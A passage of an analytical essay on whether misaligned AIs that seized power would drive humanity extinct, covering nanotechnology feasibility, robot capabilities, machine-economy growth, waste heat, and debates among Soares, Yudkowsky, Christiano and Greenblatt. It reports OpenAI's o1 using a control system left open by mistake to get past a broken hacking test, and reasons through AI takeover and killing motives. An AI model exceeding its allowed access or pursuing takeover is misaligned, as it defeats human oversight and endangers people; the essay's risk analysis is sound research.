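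In 2000 Freitas himself called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, though he would have let computer simulations continue. So he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to prohibit. A narrow ban like the one Freitas wanted would be easier to accept, since companies would lose little by obeying it, but it would not slow the spread of factories that need no workers.

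John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected in 2000 that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They noted that genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until protests and consumer boycotts forced companies to retreat. Their example is close to Jedlička's point about resistance, and it suggests that people can slow a technology without agreeing to abandon it. However, consumers could boycott the food easily because they had plenty of other things to eat.

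### Can anyone build an assembler?

Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's molecular assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which they argued about it. Smalley had earlier raised two objections. A machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny "fingers", which would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. The atoms it was moving would also stick to the fingers.

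Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position, while ordinary chemical bonds held the other atoms in place. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in every cell, also work without them.

Smalley challenged the comparison with enzymes. He said that the ones he knew of work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would do the job water does in a cell, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react.

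Smalley was not convinced. He agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one, much as you cannot make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

By the end, they were disagreeing about how many useful reactions machines could perform by positioning molecules, which only experiments could answer. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2006. Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It judged that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such manufacturing could eventually use, or its error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The committee compared the field to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which reached space within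 a few decades, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It wanted funding to go to researchers who could produce experiments.

### What laboratories can do now

Those experiments have begun. A scanning tunneling microscope normally scans a surface with a sharp metal tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method that reverses this arrangement. Tall molecules stand on a surface, a flat silicon chip moves above them, and each molecule acts as a tip that produces an image of the chip. The molecules can also alter the chip by reacting with it. The first experiments removed chosen hydrogen atoms.

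In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to add carbon. They worked at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool molecule carried two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers cleared hydrogen from a chosen spot on the chip, removed the iodine and moved the chip towards the tool in tiny steps, with the voltage off. When a bond formed, they pulled the chip and tool apart, and the carbon pair stayed on the chip. This seems to avoid the old problem of picking up an atom and then letting go of it, because the carbon starts out as part of the tool (Future Timeline, 2026).

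The first carbon pair landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Three further steps placed a second pair beside the first and then lengthened each pair into a chain of four atoms. Their success rates ranged from 84% to 97%. The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues show is an X of 18 carbon atoms.

In a companion paper from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used bare silicon without preparing the spot first. Their tool left its carbon on the chip in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which is the sort of unreliable chemistry Smalley predicted. They then replaced a germanium atom at the tool's core with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of −196°C. This supports Drexler's reply that chemists who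 get the wrong product can choose different reactants.

These results count against Smalley's doubts about precise chemistry on dry surfaces in a vacuum. His guess that the list of possible reactions is very short could still be right, because the list so far is mainly adding carbon pairs and removing hydrogen or silicon atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the three main papers, so two leading theorists of self-replicating machines are now helping to test whether their ideas work.

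The experiments are still far from producing an assembler. At one carbon pair a minute, a microscope would take about 950 years to place a billion atoms. At 93% success per placement and without corrections, a pattern of nine pairs would come out perfectly about half the time, and a pattern of 100 pairs less than once in a thousand attempts. None of this equipment can copy itself. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to design a working nanofactory, the first known attempt to comprehensively describe an experimental route to one did not come until 2025.

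It is unclear whether AI has sped up this work. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to compare microscope images, while Cowie and colleagues used conventional quantum chemistry to simulate their reactions. AI could plausibly help by designing better tool molecules or operating many microscopes at once. The extinction argument involves future AIs far more capable than today's, so slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence about how quickly those AIs could develop nanotechnology. But they would still have to wait for experiments, since better planning does not make cold vacuum equipment work faster.

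### If nanotechnology never works

Most of the extinction argument would still hold without nanotechnology. Firms could still replace workers with AI, and states could still fear falling behind. Moravec's robot industries outbid people for matter, energy and space without molecular machinery. Critch and Tsimerman's story needs only humanoid robots and solar panels.

Without nanotechnology, the argument would lose non-living grey goo and weapons that depend on molecular assemblers. The process would also be slower, because machines would have to take over mines, chip plants and power stations one by one, giving people longer to notice and object. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance with nanotechnology might lower premise 3 (that machines can do without people) to 70% and premise 5 (that nobody stops them in time) to 60% without it. The chance of extinction by this route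 would then fall from about 33% to about 22%. These reductions are guesses, but even fairly large ones leave much of the risk in place.

Even if Smalley was right about dry assemblers, other kinds of molecular factory might still be possible. Cells already copy themselves and build with molecular precision, and the National Research Council reported that many biotechnologists expect much future manufacturing to be based on modified biological systems. Such water-based factories could not make steel or silicon chips directly, and Smalley thought any water-based replicator would have many weaknesses. A machine economy that used these factories would still need ordinary robots and heavy industry to make its computers and power stations.

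## Could machines run without people, and what would their growth do to the Earth?

Without people, robots would have to make and fit their own replacement parts, such as a new gearbox for a worn-out knee. They would need steel, lubricant and cutting tools, so they would also have to run mines, smelters, chemical plants and the power stations that supply them. They would need computer chips too. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts.

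Premise 3 requires machines to do all of this, including the repairs. The economy could still grow if they did only most of it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But that economy would gradually break down if those people died, so whoever ran it would have a practical reason to keep them alive.

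But a machine economy could do without many human jobs. Binder describes one made up largely of construction, machining and assembly, done by robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. It could grow just as fast even if AI never learned to look after children.

### How good are the robots?

The best general-purpose AI models can already steer a humanoid robot, but they are bad at using its hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test of nine models on a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including every attempt to take a part from a conveyor and fit it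 onto a cart.

On every attempt, all nine models walked the robot across a room without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. They repeatedly had trouble grasping objects. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model that got a box onto a shelf pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

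Whole jobs are harder than single tasks. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, covers another November test, Robots' Last Exam, which gave nine models 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. No model finished any of them with a realistic two-armed robot body, but Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when the models could use free-floating grippers.

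Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks, or about 58%. If a job had five such tasks and the robot had one try at each, it would finish the job only about 6% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, but it can't retry after some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

Specialised models do better on narrow work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each car needed and succeeded 96% of the time.

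A machine economy would consist of this kind of work, but if robots fail one time in 25, people still have a lot to fix. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, says developers have to choose between high accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones.

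General-purpose models are also slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that Astra can work out exactly where a gripper should go, but needs seconds of computation between movements. Some of this delay is easy to remove. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new control software that let it send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median of four minutes.

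Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) predicts that robots will need many years, and maybe decades, to match human workers. A robot has run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human record, but picking up a can of Coke can still be very hard for a robot. Robots also have to work for hours without breaking down and keep track of long jobs such as rebuilding an engine. According to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand comes close to its combination of strength, sensitivity and toughness.

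Binder doesn't think machines need such good hands. People who have lost a hand farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Since the late 1940s, operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms. These cases suggest that crude hands are good enough for much industrial work if a capable mind controls them. They are weaker evidence about upkeep, because people maintained the hooks and arms. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used robots to build robots for more than 20 years and can leave parts of its factories unattended for weeks. People still supply the materials and repair the machines, however.

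### How fast could robot-built industry grow?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were made for research and marketing because few could do useful work. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might reach 5 to 10 million.

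Factory construction times and the supply of gearboxes would limit the production of humanoid robots at first. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and today's output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Even 10 million robots a year is small beside the world's workforce of more than three billion. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, matching that workforce would take a century at a constant rate, even if no robots wore out. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots.

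Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did the work. Suppose a group of mines, power plants and factories is worth $100 million and can build $110 million of equipment like its own in a year. If $10 million of the old equipment wears out, the group doubles in size by the end of the year. If it sends half its output to people, it grows by 45% and takes about 22 months to double. Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no workers. Binder says today's economy also consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

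To find realistic numbers, he used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The table for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity and ore a smelter needs. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

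Binder added the cost of robots and chips and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small share of the total cost.

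Companies would have a strong reason to start using robots. A $30,000 robot that works day and night and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Growth would still begin slowly, because the first robots would need machine tools that are already scarce. In Binder's model of the early years, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

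Binder assumes no new technology, which probably makes his estimate of growth too low in some respects. But he also starts from AI that can do all human cognitive work, and he says today's systems are not close to that. Mining could be a bigger obstacle than he allows. He argues that it makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow the economy. But even cheap inputs can take a long time to arrive. A new mine now typically takes more than 15 years to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on permits and finance, which a machine economy might skip, but some goes on drilling and digging. A doubling time of two or three years is therefore a safer guess than one year, and it would still be about ten times as fast as growth at 3% a year.

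### How much heat can the Earth take?

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while people use about 20 terawatts. Human energy use would therefore have to grow 60-fold, to 1,200 terawatts, to equal 1% of the absorbed sunlight. The time this takes is:

years = ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

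At 3% growth a year, the answer is 4.09 ÷ 0.0296, or about 139 years. At 100% growth a year, or one doubling, it is 4.09 ÷ 0.693, or just under six years. The table continues the calculation, assuming all the energy is new heat.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use (terawatts) | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 139 | 5.9 | 0.7°C |
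| 10% | 12,000 | 216 | 9.2 | 7°C |
| 100% | 120,000 | 294 | 12.6 | 55°C |

The last column, like Freitas's calculation for replicators, relies on the law that a warmer planet radiates more heat. It leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would more than double the first two figures. One per cent is about as much extra heat as is now trapped by all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. That much heat would do great harm but would not kill everyone.

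The extinction argument depends on the later rows of the table. Models of how the Earth would respond to a brighter Sun suggest that at about 10% to 20% extra heat, very moist air can no longer radiate energy away fast enough, and the oceans begin to evaporate for good. The heat would endanger people well before that. When hot air is so humid that sweating can't cool the skin below 35°C, even a healthy person in the shade dies within hours. Many industrial electronics work in air at 70°C, so machines could keep running in places where nobody could live outdoors.

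Energy use may grow more slowly than output, as it has in rich countries for decades. Binder's slow start would also delay the heat. If the first two doublings of energy use took six years in total and later ones took a year each, energy use would reach the 1% mark after about ten years. If the later ones took two years each, it would take about 14. An economy this large could also put its hottest industries in space, or block a little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The heat is therefore dangerous mainly if whoever runs the machines doesn't care about the climate, or if rivals can't agree on who should limit their energy use.

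### Why the source of the energy matters

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. If a fusion plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity, producing 20 units of electricity would add 50 units of heat to the Earth, 30 at the plant and 20 wherever people or machines used the power. A satellite that collected sunlight and beamed the energy down would also add heat, because some of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. Supplying 20 units of electricity this way would add a little over 20 units of heat, because the receiver on the ground would turn some of the beam into heat.

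Panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a field that reflects 20 and absorbs 80. A dark panel there might reflect only 10 and absorb 90, turning 20 of those into electricity. That electricity becomes heat somewhere else, so all 90 units still end up as heat, 10 more than without the panel. On pale desert sand that reflects 35 units, the panel would add 25, which is no better than beamed power.

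Land, rather than heat, limits ground-based solar power. Generating 1,200 terawatts of electricity at the output given earlier for one person's plot would take nearly four-fifths of the land outside Antarctica. The rest might still have room for farms. An economy that grew further would have to float its panels on the sea or turn to fusion or space, and then heat would matter again.

Burning fuel would damage the climate sooner than the direct heat would. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and gas could last much longer. If emissions doubled every year from today's level, six years of burning would release about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as people have released since 1850. It would use up only about 0.2% of the oxygen in the air. Oxygen eventually runs short in Critch's production web story, but ordinary burning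 could not cause that for a very long time. Pollution that harms people but not machines, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, is a more plausible danger.

### Death by default and death by design

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if misaligned AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans, or use up the living world for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AIs made some effort to keep them alive, and whether they would is a separate question.

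In 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Vermeer summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

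They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

Disease could plausibly cause human extinction, but killing everyone would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would also try to stay isolated.

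The researchers thought people could survive if ordinary climate change accelerated, if necessary by moving to the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to evade international monitoring and get them produced on a huge scale. So the hypothesis held up fairly well for nuclear war and less well for the other two threats.

Vermeer lists four capabilities that an AI would need:

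- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without human support after society began to collapse.

He thinks the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, though he accepts that somebody might create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

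This is compatible with Redwood Research's claim, because the two concern different situations. Vermeer and his colleagues imagined an AI that sets out to kill people in a world much like today's, with existing warheads and industry, and governments watching for trouble. Redwood Research imagines a world in which AIs have already won and are expanding industry far beyond its present size. The whole planet becomes unfit to live on, so nobody has to find the last survivors, as an attacker in RAND's scenarios would.

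RAND's findings make it harder to believe that moderate warming or the loss of most farmland would kill everyone, since some people would move or find other food. But its finding about potent greenhouse gases makes the side-effect argument more plausible. An attacker would have to produce these gases in secret, while a much larger machine economy might release them as ordinary waste if nobody enforced the rules that now limit them.

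*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply published by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing nearly as many people as extinction would require. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, if it wanted to.

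The Rotterdam example shows how few deaths it can take to win control, but most of the Dutch population outlived the occupation. Control makes extinction easier, but it isn't a reason to expect extinction. One reader of the reply asked for a concrete method of killing everyone that RAND had missed. Waste heat is a possible answer. It could kill everyone even if no AI wanted people dead, but only if machines could keep industry growing after people were gone. That ability is much the same as the fourth capability on Vermeer's list.

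## Would AIs that held all the power let people live?

If misaligned AIs held effectively all the power and their growing industry was making the Earth unlivable, people would survive only if the AIs had a reason to spare them that outweighed whatever the AIs would have to give up to do so.

### The case from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argues that an AI that did not care about people at all would kill them because it could use the matter in their bodies and the energy they live off. It could burn plants and animals as fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

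Soares argues that an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the living world's, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He is answering a common reply, which is that space holds far more energy than the Earth does, so the AI might as well leave people alone and mine asteroids. He recalls that burning the life on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. The average for the whole planet is probably only a few days' worth of sunlight, which would hardly matter to an AI that already had the Sun. The loss of sunlight is therefore a much more serious danger than the AI burning forests for energy.

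An AI with modest wants might stop after building a few solar panels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI company would count such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He adds that training AIs to solve hard problems also teaches them not to give up. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Persisting at a task set by people is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy. But if several AIs share power, one that wants that much would be enough to endanger people, unless the others restrain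 it.

People could also be a threat to the AIs. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who argued with him in the comments, thinks watching them would take few resources. An AI civilization could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and the guards would need little energy compared with the person. So this motive for killing is strongest just after a takeover, while the AIs' control is still weak.

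Soares argues that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, so the survival of cows doesn't show that a powerful AI would let people live. If laboratories learn to grow cheap meat, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car arrived. A capable enough AI could likewise rearrange a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner.

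Most of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even fewer would have survived if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride (*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In *Resources for Chapter 5*, also in the supplement, they rest much of their case that AI wouldn't keep people around on two claims: that an AI could nearly always find a better way to get what it wanted than using people, and that it probably wouldn't care about them even slightly.

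The argument has to depend mostly on the second claim. Few people own a horse, but those who do keep several million alive in the United States alone. If AIs were as fond of people as people are of horses, most of humanity might die, but the species would survive.

### What sparing people would cost

Keeping a pile of 41 stones in the house would cost next to nothing, but hardly anybody does it. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of the supplement. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is tiny for an AI that can harvest a star. But most people don't spare the sugar it would take to feed the nearest anthill. (Farms waste most of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding people in the ordinary way takes about 4,000 times as much energy. Even that is only about one part in 100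 billion of what the Sun gives off.)

Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing sunlight to money. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He says asking an AI to leave people that much is like asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault won't send to a stranger. Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that being rich does not make anyone pay for a goal they don't share. He is right about that, but as the objection shows, an AI would need to be only slightly generous to leave people the sunlight they need.

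In a reply to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. He thinks that with so little to gain, even a very weak preference about people, for or against, would matter more than the resources. The world's yearly output is about $100 trillion, so a trillionth of it is $100. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting wildlife, and would spend more to avoid killing strangers it hardly cares about.

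Most of the cost is lost time. AIs that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow them by something more like a month than a year. Delay matters to an AI with ambitions in space because the universe is expanding. Each year, about one part in five billion of the galaxies that a spacecraft could ever reach slips out of reach for good. The cost is therefore:

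share of resources lost = delay in years ÷ 5 billion

A month's delay costs about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

That is a tiny share of the total, but about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, so a month's delay would put roughly a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, out of reach. In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, one critic argued that the AI would consider this absolute loss rather than the share. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it but prefer the extra stars more.

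Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he meant a different kind of caring. An AI might be willing to give up a billionth of what it owned to keep people alive, however much it owned. He thinks many people care this way, since hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain one more galaxy. So the two sides can agree about how much of an AI's resources it would take to keep people alive and still disagree about whether people would survive, because they expect AIs to have different kinds of preference.

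Nobody can yet say which kind a superintelligence would have. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as getting all its goals right. In a 2023 exchange under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says Yudkowsky agrees because people became kind through accidents, such as needing to trade favours and understanding others by empathy, and AIs will not share that history. Christiano answers that this only weakens the evidence from humans, who are the only example anyone has seen, and doesn't show that kindness is rare among other minds.

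### When a little kindness is not enough

Christiano nevertheless thinks that a takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to AI society as a whole, but it can seriously harm one AI's position if a rival uses those days to get ahead.

Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, which double every month. If one of them stops for a month to build shelters for people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third, and it could then lose the rest in a war. Both AIs could pause together and lose very little, just as the two haulage firms could both keep their managers, but each would have to trust the other to do it. Without that trust, the AIs would abandon people under the same competitive pressure that led people to hand over power.

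Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong for the others. That would end the race, but whether people lived would then depend on that AI's preferences.

Christiano thinks two other reasons for AIs to kill people are more likely than pure indifference. Weak AIs might kill many people during the takeover, for example by carrying out threats to make governments back down. AIs might also have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

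A slightly kind AI could also fail to save people because it is impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1% of the value of what it wanted, hundreds of millions of times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI might prefer a deal with people that gave it some of what it wanted sooner. A kind AI might also never get round to saving anyone, just as companies and governments are bad at pursuing very minor goals that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

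Even an AI that did act might not save the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the planet would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which would in turn take more than keeping them only as uploads. He suggests that the uploads would need around a trillionth of all resources. An AI that did only the minimum might therefore boil the oceans while keeping people alive in sealed shelters, or scan everybody's brain and discard the bodies.

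Soares also worries that an AI might care about something like people without caring about the actual people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares says he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly decide to improve people until nothing they valued about themselves was left.

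Christiano replies that people who try to help a creature usually stop when it clearly hates the help. He argues that an AI that cared about what existing people wanted would likewise not replace them with better ones. Others in the exchange doubt that such respect is common or lasting. One loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Another asks why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepts that AIs might care about people in ways that people would hate. He rejects only the claim that AIs would care so little about people that they would use them for their atoms.

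Human behaviour offers evidence for both sides. People set aside land for wild animals that are no use to them, but they also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year because they like the taste. They are kindest to animals when it requires little sacrifice. That supports Christiano if sparing people would take a 60-billionth of all resources, but it bodes badly for people if AIs are racing each other.

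### Rewards from far away

Some people hope that distant civilizations would reward an AI for sparing humanity. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi suggests that a civilization whose own AI turned out well could run many simulated worlds in which AIs take over, and give ten real planets to any AI that spared the simulated people. An AI that had just taken over the Earth couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might give up one planet for the chance of winning ten. If it wanted as many planets as possible, the trade would be worthwhile whenever it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above one in 11. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored copies of human minds to aliens, but he wouldn't rely on a rescue. He thinks successful civilizations may be too rare to offer much, would struggle to guess what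 each AI wanted, and might have better uses for their planets. He also thinks losing the rest of the universe would be a much bigger disaster than losing the Earth, and a rescue wouldn't prevent it.

### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25% and expected deaths are about 50% of people now living. Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, so 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance that everyone dies or no one does.

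He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it is about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail through impatience, an industrial race or a mistake. The chance that a motive exists and works is therefore:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would prevent some of the failures, and he accepts that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, industry kills a large share of people in about 25% of takeovers and kills everyone in 15%. Expected deaths from industry are about 30%. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other cases in which a large share of people die add 7, and cases with fewer deaths add about 7 more.

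AIs that actively want people dead add less to the risk. People appear constantly in the material AIs learn from, so an AI might end up with some strange and deadly preference about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not keep such a specific preference. He gives an 8% chance of many deaths by this route and a 4% chance of extinction.

The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, because they would find it harder to win without reducing the number of opponents. Failed attempts could also kill huge numbers of people, for instance if one of many rogue AIs released a pandemic. But Greenblatt observes that human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population, and that mass killing might provoke a stronger response than slowly gaining power. Critics replied that coup leaders avoid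 killing people partly because they want someone to rule, and AIs might not want that. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% expected |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
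| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% expected |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% expected |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% after allowing for overlap. Greenblatt puts the combined chance at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die from all causes, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of people who die and brings it to about 51%.

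Only the deaths from industry are strictly side effects. An AI can also kill people in order to take power, or because it wants them dead. So about 15 of the 25 percentage points are directly relevant to the claim that people will die out without anyone intending it.

Greenblatt also defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover, and he doesn't count people as dead if they agreed to become uploads. A world of willing uploads with no human bodies would still count as biological extinction, which is a reason to think the probability of biological extinction is higher than his figure.

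The estimate also depends heavily on payments from other civilizations. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them a good enough reason to spare people at about 75%, provided that they take such trades seriously and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. If trade were given no weight and his other assumptions stayed the same, the chance would be 35%, and industry would kill a large share of people in about 70% of takeovers instead of 25%.

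His figures have changed a good deal. Commenting on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that if they did, they would kill everyone, which makes a 33% chance of extinction. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again and put the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion at perhaps 25%. With that figure in place of 15%, the chance of extinction from all three causes would be about 32%.

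Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also thinks people should act much the same whether the right answer is 10% or 90%, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone lived. Christiano similarly considers a 50% chance of everyone being killed almost as alarming as a 95% chance.

### Would people fight back?

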